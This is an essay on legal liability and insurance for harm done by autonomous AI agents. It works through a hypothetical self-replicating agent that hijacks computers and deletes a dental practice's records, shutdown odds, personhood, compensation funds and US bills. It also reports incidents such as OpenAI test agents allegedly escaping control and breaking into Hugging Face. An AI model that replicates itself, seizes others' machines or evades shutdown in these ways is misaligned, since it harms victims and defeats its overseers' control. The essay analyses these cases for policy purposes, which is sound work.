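A developer that published the model after the 2026 tests could hardly call replication unforeseeable, but it could point to common practice. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has removed autonomous replication from the abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it. Such evidence helps a defendant but does not decide the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried such radios, but Judge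 Learned Hand held the owners responsible because an entire industry can be too slow to take a sensible precaution.

The EU's Digital Services Act protects a hosting company from liability for what its customers store, as long as it does not know about anything illegal and acts quickly once it does. The practice should therefore send the Dutch company a precise complaint. If the company ignores the complaint and the copy does harm again, the company can lose this protection, though the practice would still have to prove a breach of duty under national law.

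A claim against the owner of a hijacked computer would probably fail. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema in Scotland and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owner was not liable because it had not known that vandals were getting in. A family with an infected TV box has an even stronger case. The result could be different for someone who finds a copy of the agent on a machine, sees that it is earning money and decides to leave it running, because that person has become its operator.

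**Causation by a particular copy.** The practice discovers that three copies used its stolen password that night, from servers belonging to three different companies. To succeed against one of those companies, the practice must show a more than one in two chance that the company hosted the copy that deleted the files. If nothing distinguishes the copies, the chance is only one in three. The practice would not need to identify the copy in a claim against the creator, if the creator were found, because none of the three would have existed without the creator's decision.

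American courts sometimes help a victim who cannot prove which of several defendants caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from, so the Supreme Court of California made each hunter liable unless that hunter could prove the pellet was not his. The rule applied because both hunters had been careless. Three hosting companies that each ran a copy of a customer's agent without knowing about it have probably done nothing wrong, so the rule would not apply to them. The copies' behaviour may not show which one caused the harm, because all three run the same model with the same instructions.

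**Criminal intent.** If the creator told the agent to take over strangers' computers, a prosecutor could argue that the creator intended the break-ins, as the jury in *Morris* found. Using software to carry them out would not be much of a defence. Mukherjee and Chang draw on the "innocent agent" doctrine, under which an adult who sends a small child to steal a purse is guilty of the theft. But the creator here said only "make money and keep running", which a person could obey lawfully by renting every machine, so the prosecutor would need evidence that the creator knew how the agent was likely to do it. Even then, an American federal trial cannot begin while the defendant is missing.

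**Shutdown.** Hosts can remove the copies without deciding who is to blame, but they have to find nearly all of them. Suppose each attempt has a 95% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of removing all 40 is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about 13%, and on average two copies survive. At 99% per attempt, the chance of removing all of them is still only 67%. Zhou and Freeman expect replicators on cheap devices to double in number over a period of days. If the period is three days, two surviving copies become 40 again in about 13 days, which is far less time than a formal request between governments usually takes.

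The defenders have some advantages. A model is a large file, and internet providers could notice TV boxes sending such files to one another. Rented machines also shut down when the agent can no longer pay for them. If the 28 machines cost $250 a month each, $30,000 lasts a little over four months unless the agent earns more. Anthropic nevertheless thinks people should prepare for a world in which replicators "are here to stay", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

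**Compensation.** The wallet legally belongs to the creator, so a court can order that its money go towards the practice's judgment. Enforcing that order requires the wallet's secret key, and the agent and the creator may be the only ones who have it. Enforcement is easier if the money is in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency that a company backs with ordinary assets, because that company can often freeze it. But the practice could recover at most what remains of $30,000, and other victims may want a share. Without a fund for victims of untraceable defendants, the practice bears most of the loss.

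### Tigers and reservoirs

The law often makes people who keep dangerous things pay for the harm those things do if they escape, even without proof of carelessness. Under the Animals Act 1971, which applies in England and Wales, the keeper of a tiger is liable for any damage it does. A keeper who loses or gives up an animal remains its keeper until someone else becomes one, so releasing the animal does not end the keeper's liability.

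A similar rule for agents would work well in parts of the 40-copy case. The creator would be liable for every copy, regardless of testing or safeguards, and disappearing would not end that liability. Under the Act, someone who takes in a stray animal to stop it doing damage, or to return it, does not become its keeper just by doing so. A security researcher who captures a copy to study it would need the same protection.

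The main difficulty is deciding which agents the strictest rule should cover. The Act applies that rule to species, such as tigers, that are not usually domesticated in the British Isles and are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained. A dog's keeper is generally liable without fault only if they knew that the dog had some unusual and dangerous characteristic. Most agents are more like dogs. A legislature could reserve the strict rule for agents deliberately equipped to copy themselves, but it would then miss an agent that unexpectedly starts doing so. Blycha and colleagues add that strict liability for everyone who deploys an agent would discourage people from using agents at all, unless they have a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

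The other common comparison is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. They failed to deal properly with old mine shafts underneath it, and the water burst through and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been careless, but the House of Lords held him liable under the rule that someone who brings a thing onto their land that is likely to do harm if it escapes must keep it in at their own risk.

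This sounds a lot like a laboratory that keeps a dangerous model in a test environment, but English courts have since narrowed the rule. The use of the land must be extraordinary, the type of damage must be foreseeable, and the claim must concern harm to someone's land or rights over it. After *Transco v Stockport* (2003), a victim cannot use the rule to claim for personal injury. The dental practice's claim would fail too, because it lost data. The creator may also have had no land for the agent to escape from, since the first copy probably ran on a rented server. Australia's highest court abolished the rule as a separate form of liability in 1994 and made it part of negligence.

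Many American states go further and apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, whether or not anything escapes from land. Releasing an agent that copies itself onto strangers' machines would be a good candidate, because hardly anyone does it and taking care after the release cannot make it safe. But this liability covers physical harm to people and property, so the practice would again have to argue that its deleted files were property.

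Even if courts accepted either comparison, strict liability would only remove the need to prove carelessness. It would be most useful against a laboratory whose model had escaped, because the laboratory can pay. The dental practice could probably prove that the agent's creator was careless, but it cannot find the creator.

### Software that nobody owns

American courts have dealt with software that keeps running after its makers give up control. Tornado Cash is a service on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes different people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily trace it. It uses smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that carry out transactions automatically. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the power to change or remove some of these contracts. In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list because North Korean hackers had laundered stolen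 money through it. Six users sued the Treasury over the listing.

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court ruled for the users. The 1977 sanctions statute lets the government block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The court held that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own or control them or stop others from using them. It accepted that the statute had not anticipated such technology but said only Congress could update it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

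The ruling interprets one statute and binds only the federal courts in three states, but the same problem could arise with other laws that work by blocking somebody's property. If an agent had no owner, a government might have nothing to list. The 40 copies are easier to deal with than Tornado Cash in one respect, because each is an ordinary file on a computer whose owner can delete it. The people who build such software can also still be prosecuted. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on two other charges.

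The Ooki DAO case had the opposite outcome. A company called bZeroX ran a cryptocurrency trading platform. In 2021 its founders transferred control of the platform to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group with no directors whose members vote with digital tokens. One founder said this would make the platform "future-proof" against regulators. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, sued the DAO in 2022 for offering illegal trading services, and delivered the papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post on its forum.

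In December 2022 William Orrick, a federal judge in California, held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group of people that can be sued under a common name. In June 2023 he ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. Outside groups had argued in the DAO's favour, but he entered the final judgment because the DAO itself never appeared in court, which makes the judgment a weaker precedent.

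The dental practice could cite the case to justify sending court papers to an agent's online account, but the main holding would not help it. The DAO was liable as a group of people who voted, and the agent has no members. Even if the 40 copies exchange messages, that does not make them an association of persons. The holding would help if investors had bought tokens that let them vote on the agent's strategy. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a separate 2023 case about the same platform, another federal judge allowed customers to argue that voting token holders were partners and so personally liable for a $55 million theft.

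### Whether to make agents legal persons

If there is no person to sue for harm done by an agent, a legislature could make the agent itself a legal person. Leibo and colleagues treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide as it finds useful. A company, for example, can own land but cannot vote. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person without claiming that it was conscious. An agent with no owner could therefore have duties, and a way for courts to enforce them, but few or no rights.

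Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software, an idea they take from the arrest of ships. A shipowner may be abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so maritime law lets a creditor bring a claim against the ship itself. If nobody comes forward to pay, the court can sell the ship.

A ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time, whereas a copy of an agent has little resale value, and arresting one of the 40 copies leaves 39 running. It is also unclear whether the copies would be one legal person or 40. If each were a separate person, the copy that deleted the patient records might have no money while the others held all of it. If they were all one person, someone would have to prove that a given program was a copy of that agent and not another program using the same public model. Leibo and colleagues accept that personhood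 requires a stable way to identify the agent, and suggest registration or a cryptographic address, but an agent evading control is unlikely to have registered.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein want to give AI systems some rights for a different reason. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that an AI system with its own goals and no legal protection has little to lose by fighting people who might switch it off, and that people who expect this have reason to act first. They would let such systems own property, make contracts and sue for wrongs, so that both sides gain more from trade than from conflict. An agent would then have less reason to break into computers, because it could rent them lawfully.

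This argument works only if every copy of an AI system has fairly stable goals and responds to incentives. It also addresses future conflict more than present victims. The dental practice would benefit only if the agent had earned enough to pay it. Xu goes further and imagines agents whose main penalty for misconduct is a loss of reputation. That penalty may deter an agent that needs repeat customers, but it does not compensate victims.

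Opponents object that a company could use such a legal person to avoid liability. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant made this argument in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), when the European Parliament was discussing a status of "electronic person" for advanced robots. A company could place a risky agent in a shell entity with $1,000, keep the profits, and tell victims to sue the entity. Mukherjee and Chang also want responsibility to stay with people and companies.

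Any limited status would need to leave an agent's creator fully liable if someone later found them. Supporters can reply that there is nobody to shield if an agent has no owner, but a company could pretend that its agent had no owner. Under Roman law, slaves had no legal personality, but a master could give a slave a fund for doing business, known as the *peculium*. Mukherjee and Chang explain that the master was fully liable for transactions he had ordered, but otherwise creditors could generally claim only up to the value of the fund. A similar rule today could leave the dental practice with $30,000 at most, even if the agent's creator turned out to be rich.

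Idaho banned legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did in 2024. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. These bans may not stop a program from acting through a company's legal personhood. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that under some American company statutes, a founder could set up a company, bind it by contract to follow a program's decisions, and then leave it with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that this works, since many of these statutes dissolve a company that has no members.

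The bans also do not prevent a court from acting against an agent's money. American law allows lawsuits against things without treating them as people. The federal government once sued 64,695 pounds of shark fins, for example. On the same basis, a state could let courts seize an ownerless agent's wallet and order hosts to delete its copies.

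## Making sure the victim is paid

If a court seized the runaway agent's wallet and found $2,000 in it, the dental practice in Leeds would still bear most of its £90,000 loss. An ordinary company can leave its victims just as badly off if the harm exceeds its assets. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, and it has less reason to prevent a disaster it could never pay for.

### A developer with too little to lose

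Suppose a developer has $1 billion in assets and runs a 1% risk of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

but the developer cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only

0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million

A precaution that costs $40 million would halve the risk and prevent $50 million of expected harm. But it would save the developer only $5 million, so the developer skips it. Strict liability would not help, because the developer would save no more than that even if it always lost in court.

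Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that if a potential disaster would already bankrupt the developer and exhaust its insurance, making it ten times worse would not change the developer's financial calculations.

A defendant who expects not to be identified has a similar incentive. If victims could trace this developer only one time in four, its expected loss would fall to $2.5 million, and the precaution would save it $1.25 million.

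The largest technology companies are much harder to bankrupt. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial insurance, and finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that much themselves. Smaller AI companies might not be able to. Even the largest companies could struggle to pay in the worst cases. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, mention possible damages in the hundreds of billions if an AI system controlling critical infrastructure failed.

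### Insurance, capital, pools and the state

The table applies the main remedies to the same developer, which will take the precaution only if it saves more than $40 million.

| Remedy | What the precaution saves the developer | What victims of the disaster receive |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $1 billion |
| $9 billion of insurance, cheaper for careful developers | $50 million | $10 billion |
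| $9 billion of insurance at a flat price | $5 million | $10 billion |
| Minimum capital of $10 billion | $50 million | $10 billion |
| Pool of ten such developers, each paying up to $1 billion | $5 million, plus $45 million for the other nine | $10 billion |
| Free state guarantee | $5 million | $10 billion |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Up to $50 million | $1 billion |

Insurance has to be compulsory here, because a judgment-proof company gains little by insuring against losses it would never pay. A premium that only covers expected claims falls from $90 million to $45 million when the developer takes the precaution. This gives the developer a reason to take it only if the insurer can check the precaution and adjusts the premium accordingly. With a flat premium, victims are still paid, but the developer is no more careful than before.

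Insurance can even make a company more careless, since the insurer pays for its mistakes. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes companies safer. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that even a crude premium based on a company's size would discourage reckless expansion. Trout works for a start-up that sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in the answer, but he concedes that insurers sometimes reduce liability without reducing harm. After some cyberattacks, for example, lawyers supplied by insurers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence.

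A compulsory policy also has to pay when the policyholder has behaved badly, as British motor insurance generally does. Without a similar rule, an AI developer could meet its legal duty to insure with a policy whose exclusions left victims unpaid.

The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a talk that proposed requiring more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. The supplier of the wholesaler's invoice agent would then not have to buy the same policy as a laboratory that tests hacking models.

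A minimum capital requirement gives the developer the same incentive without relying on an insurer's judgment, but few start-ups have $10 billion to set aside. When Texas introduced a similar requirement, making oil and gas producers post bonds or other security, about 5% of them left the market, mostly small firms with worse environmental records, and pollution fell. A capital requirement for AI might drive out careful small developers as well as careless ones, and leave the market to rich companies.

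In a pool, each developer promises to help pay for the others' accidents. Our developer still saves only $5 million by taking the precaution, but the other nine save $45 million between them, so they have good reason to insist that it does. Trout favours a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and would not let developers meet an insurance requirement through a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. A captive brings in no outside money and can hardly discipline its owner.

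The state can cover losses that are too large for anyone else. Insurers restricted terrorism cover after paying out $32.5 billion for the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Congress responded with a programme that shares the cost of future attacks. Trout (2024) cites this and nuclear power as precedents for the government as insurer of last resort. But a free guarantee gives developers no reason to be careful, so the government would have to charge more for riskier activities. It would then face the same pricing problem as a private insurer, as well as pressure from lobbyists.

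### The American nuclear scheme

The United States has combined several of these remedies since 1957 under the Price-Anderson Act, which covers harm to the public from nuclear accidents. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Shared pool | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
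| Surcharge of up to 5% | The same owners | About $0.75 billion |
| Above the cap of about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Owners pay into the shared pool only after an accident whose damages exceed the site's own insurance, and they pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. No accident has come close to requiring the full amount. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses straight away, and some families later returned what they had not spent.

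Reactor owners must accept all liability to the public, so a victim does not have to work out whether the owner or the maker of a valve was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, owners must also give up most of their legal defences. Both rules would work well for an AI model that escapes from a laboratory. If the law made the laboratory solely liable, victims would not also have to sue its software suppliers and hosting companies.

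The shared pool would need more adjustment. If five AI developers replaced the 95 reactors, each would have to promise $3 billion to raise the same $15 billion. Alphabet could manage that, but it could ruin a start-up, so contributions would have to depend on size or risk. The scheme also relies on knowing where every reactor is and who owns it. Nobody has a list of all the copies of an open-weight model, and the people who alter them would not be in the pool. Finally, the scheme pays mainly for injury and property damage, so it does not cover much of the harm that agents cause, such as corrupted ledgers.

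The liability cap is the feature I would be most reluctant to copy. Supporters say it made the industry possible and gives victims a reliable source of money. Critics call it a subsidy. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while the American cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. A developer with a liability cap has the same incentive as a judgment-proof one, because it pays nothing for harm above the cap.

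Other countries have no cap. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) lists unlimited liability for reactor operators in Germany and Japan. Operators must still have financial security of €2.5 billion for German nuclear power plants and ¥120 billion for large Japanese reactors.

Insurers may be better at pricing rare disasters than people expect. Trout reports that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000. But reactors change slowly, whereas a developer would already have replaced a frontier model by the time an insurer had spent a year studying it to price its risk.

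### Punitive damages for near misses

Some disasters would be too large for any insurer or pool to cover, and might leave no working court to award damages. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, therefore wants developers to pay for part of the risk before such a disaster happens. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophic.

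In the running example, the developer's assets would leave $9 billion of the harm unpaid. At a 1% risk, that is $90 million of expected harm for which nobody would ever make the developer pay. Suppose the same activity has a 20% chance of a near miss, such as an agent that escapes and does $2 million of damage before someone stops it. A court could then add punitive damages of

$90 million ÷ 0.20 = $450 million

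to the compensation for each near miss. The developer now expects to pay the missing $90 million. If the $40 million precaution also halves the chance of a near miss, it saves the developer $50 million in total, and the developer takes it.

This method does not fully work if near misses are rare. If the chance of one is 5%, the award would have to be $1.8 billion, which the developer cannot pay either. A developer with $1 billion in assets could pay the required award only if the chance were at least 9%. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that liability deters large disasters only when smaller and more likely accidents of the same kind come first.

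Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil proposes setting damages according to how closely the two risks are linked, so that a developer pays most for accidents whose prevention would also prevent a catastrophe. This is sensible in theory, but a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, about which experts disagree widely, and how much a particular precaution would reduce that chance.

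American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. That would usually limit punitive damages for the $2 million escape to less than $20 million, rather than $450 million. Weil's supporters could cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would have to persuade them or a legislature to drop that requirement.

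The proposal could also discourage companies from looking for near misses. Anthropic searched its own records and found break-ins that the victims had not noticed. A company that expected to pay $450 million for each one might not search unless the law required searches and punished concealment more heavily.

Some scholars would use liability mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues instead that liability deals directly with the main problem. The arithmetic supports this view for companies that can pay and accidents that come with warnings. If a disaster came without warnings, a regulator would have to act before it happened.

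### What insurers cover now

While scholars discuss compulsory insurance, insurers have been removing cover for harm caused by AI from existing policies. Most American business policies used not to mention AI, so they could cover such harm. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions in January 2026 for harm "arising out of" generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and wrongs such as libel from a general liability policy, and two narrower versions remove only some of this cover.

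The definition of generative AI is wide. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big “I”, quotes the definition as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". The supermarket's insurer could argue that a robot's chosen route is a response, and the supermarket would say that the exclusion is about chatbots and image generators. Courts tend to read unclear policies in the customer's favour, but the pensioner might have to wait for the result.

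Even without the exclusion, the wholesaler would probably have no cover under its general liability policy, because standard American wording does not treat electronic data as tangible property. It would need a cyber or professional liability policy, and insurers are increasingly adding exclusions to those too. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. It applies to almost any use or development of AI.

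Nobody yet knows how many insurers will use these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, has seen more requests for regulators to approve them and expects rapid adoption, though she thinks some insurers will charge extra for the risk instead. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard exclusions, argues that without them insurers might turn customers away. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

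Insurers can normally rely on most customers not having an accident on the same day. They have good reason to be nervous about AI, because one faulty model may run inside thousands of businesses and lead to many claims at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera that passes a whole production run of defective goods.

A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI. One policy, which insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering in 2025, pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did in the insurer's initial tests. If a chatbot that was right 95% of the time drops to 85%, the policy may pay for the resulting losses. It may not cover a single bad answer from a chatbot that is still right 95% of the time, even if someone was harmed by relying on that answer. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot buy enough cover for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already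 face.

Before they cover an agent, insurers can require the customer to meet a safety standard, test the agent by attacking it, and allow continuous monitoring. Cyber insurers already require basic precautions such as a second login check. For the wholesaler's agent, the obvious conditions would be a separate account, a log the agent cannot alter, and human approval before it logs in anywhere new. The approval requirement would have prevented the accident if the person reviewing the login had been paying attention.

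### The Motor Insurers' Bureau as a model

Insurance does not help a victim who cannot find the policyholder. Even the British rule that makes a self-driving car's insurer pay first requires someone to identify the car. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. The insurance industry set it up in 1946 under an agreement with the government. Every insurer that sells compulsory motor cover must belong to it and pay a levy based on market share, so insured motorists fund the compensation through their premiums.

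The victim of an untraced driver applies to the Bureau, which investigates and pays roughly what a court would have awarded. The victim still has to show that the driver was probably at fault. An equivalent fund for agents would need a different test, because software cannot be careless in the legal sense. The fund could pay whenever an agent did something that would have been wrongful if a person had done it. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses a more generous option, no-fault compensation, which pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame.

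The dental practice in Leeds would benefit greatly from such a fund, but it is less clear who should pay for it. Nobody has to insure an AI agent, so there are no compulsory premiums to levy. A levy on developers' revenue would miss those who give their models away. Charging hosting companies for the computing power they sell would cover the 28 rented machines in the 40-copy case, but not the 12 hijacked ones.

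An international fund pays for tanker spills when the shipowner cannot. It charges companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year, according to how much they receive. An agent fund could similarly charge large data centres for each unit of AI computing they sell. If British sales came to £10 billion a year (an invented figure), a levy of 0.5% would raise £50 million, enough for about 550 claims the size of the dental practice's. Most of the people paying would never have run a harmful agent. Hosting companies could pay a lower rate if they properly checked their customers' identities, which would also make operators easier to find.

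Fraud would be a bigger problem with agents than with cars. A driver could reverse into a wall and blame a stranger, so the Bureau generally refuses to pay for property damage by an untraced vehicle unless someone was also seriously hurt. An agent fund with that rule would reject claims from the dental practice and almost everyone else whose data an agent had destroyed. Without the rule, a business that had wiped its own records by mistake could blame an agent, and the business would control most of the evidence.

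The fund could ask for evidence from someone other than the claimant, such as a hosting company's log or a recovered copy of the agent. It could pay only for repairs the claimant had bought, deduct whatever a sensible backup would have saved, and take over the right to sue the agent's creator. It would also have to decide whether to cover harm done by human hackers, who can leave the same traces as an agent and cause far more claims. £50 million would not last long if the fund covered them too. If it did not, the dental practice could still qualify because investigators had found the copies, but a victim whose only evidence was a strange login address would probably get nothing.

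## Choosing among the proposed reforms

A fund for the dental practice in Leeds would need a new law, as would most other remedies for victims who get nothing today. Legislators and campaigners have written many drafts, but as of 5 December 2026 none of the main liability bills had become law. The current US Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor.

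The Trump administration doubts that new rules are needed. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law might not be strong enough, and that few precedents show who should pay or how careful a developer has to be.

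### Bills that would make developers pay

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee (congress.wiki, 2025). The bill would treat any AI system as a product and let victims sue in federal court. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product, and strictly liable for a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous at the time of sale or distribution.

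The proposed AI LEAD Act counts financial loss as harm, so a baker with a corrupted ledger could claim under it but not under the EU's product rules. In a case about defective design, a court could infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, even if nobody could identify the defect. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* says the law would apply to any claim filed after it passed, including claims over earlier harm.

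A business that merely uses an AI system could normally leave the case once a solvent developer was in court. If the developer was bankrupt or out of the court's reach, the business would be liable in its place.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has written two model bills. Its product liability bill would declare the most capable general-purpose models to be products, even if customers only use them over the internet. A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider whether a person could realistically have stopped it in time. Developers would have to keep logs and test results for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. Any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct contributed to the harm could have to pay for all of the harm.

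The Institute's other bill, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), applies only to disasters. A developer would be strictly liable if its model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The harm could come from a single event or accumulate over any twelve months. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and exempts deployers and users.

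Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed in early December. The draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That sounds like strict liability, since even a careful developer's model can do something unintended.

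Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate plan for "catastrophic" AI risks on the same day.

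Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have gone further by introducing a bill to make the operators and developers of agents criminally as well as civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) says Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Criminal liability would make a real difference only if the bill relaxed the rule that a hacker must intend the access.

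### Bills that would protect developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025), the bill would shield developers from lawsuits if they disclose how they trained a model and what its specifications are. The shield would cover errors the model makes when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client, but it would not protect reckless developers.

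Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would protect developers from liability for "critical harms". These are the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must involve a weapon of mass destruction, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer would be immune if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, followed a published safety plan before releasing the model, and published a report on its safety tests at release.

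The bill would leave ordinary law in place for smaller accidents, so a developer could owe more for a smaller accident than for a larger one. Suppose a developer is careless but not reckless, and has published the required documents. If its agents cause $900 million of damage, it may have to pay for all of it, but if they cause $1.1 billion, it pays nothing. The Institute's catastrophe bill also sets a threshold of $1 billion, but it makes the developer pay for everything above it.

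SB 3444 does not appear to have become law. Illinois lawmakers passed a different bill, SB 315, which requires outside audits of the largest developers.

| Proposal | Who is liable | Standard | Threshold | Harm during testing | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers who alter or misuse a system | Carelessness, broken promise, or strict liability for defects | None | Doubtful for an unreleased model | No exemption |
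| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers | Liability for unintended actions against third parties | Frontier models | Probably covered | Unclear |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developers | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Institute's product bill | Developers, distributors and deployers | State product liability law | Model capable of killing, badly injuring or disrupting infrastructure | Unclear | Developer liable unless an unforeseeable change caused the harm |
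| Institute's catastrophe bill | Frontier developers | Strict | More than 10²⁶ calculations, and catastrophic harm | Apparently covered | Developer liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years |
| RISE Act | Protects developers | Immunity for disclosure, unless reckless | Professional use for a client | Not covered | No special rule |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Protects developers | Immunity for disclosure, unless intentional or reckless | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Doubtful for an unreleased model | No special rule |

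### The Hugging Face incident

The catastrophe bill would not have helped Hugging Face, because nobody died and the known costs are far below $1 billion. Adding up a year of incidents would probably not help either. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Eighty incidents would reach $1 billion only if they caused an average of $12.5 million in property damage, and some may have caused none. Hugging Face could argue that it is critical infrastructure, but a disrupted model library is hard to compare to a disrupted power grid.

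The AI LEAD Act looks more promising because it counts financial loss and covers past harm. But it requires a product to have been defective when it was sold or distributed, and the model mainly responsible for the attack was for internal research, so it was never sold or distributed. In what appears to be a drafting mistake, the bill's headings also refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but its list of who can sue includes attorneys general and individuals, and not companies. Hugging Face would have to persuade a court to read the list broadly enough to include it.

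The Institute's product bill would apply only to harm that occurred after it took effect. If the attack were repeated, the victim could point out that nobody at the laboratory could have stopped the agents in time. But the victim would still face state product law's usual limits on claims involving unsold models or purely financial loss.

The draft SAFE AI Act fits the attack best, because OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face and Hugging Face had nothing to do with the test. The CLAIM Act would probably help a victim too, but how much depends on whether it removes the need to prove carelessness or only makes carelessness easier to prove.

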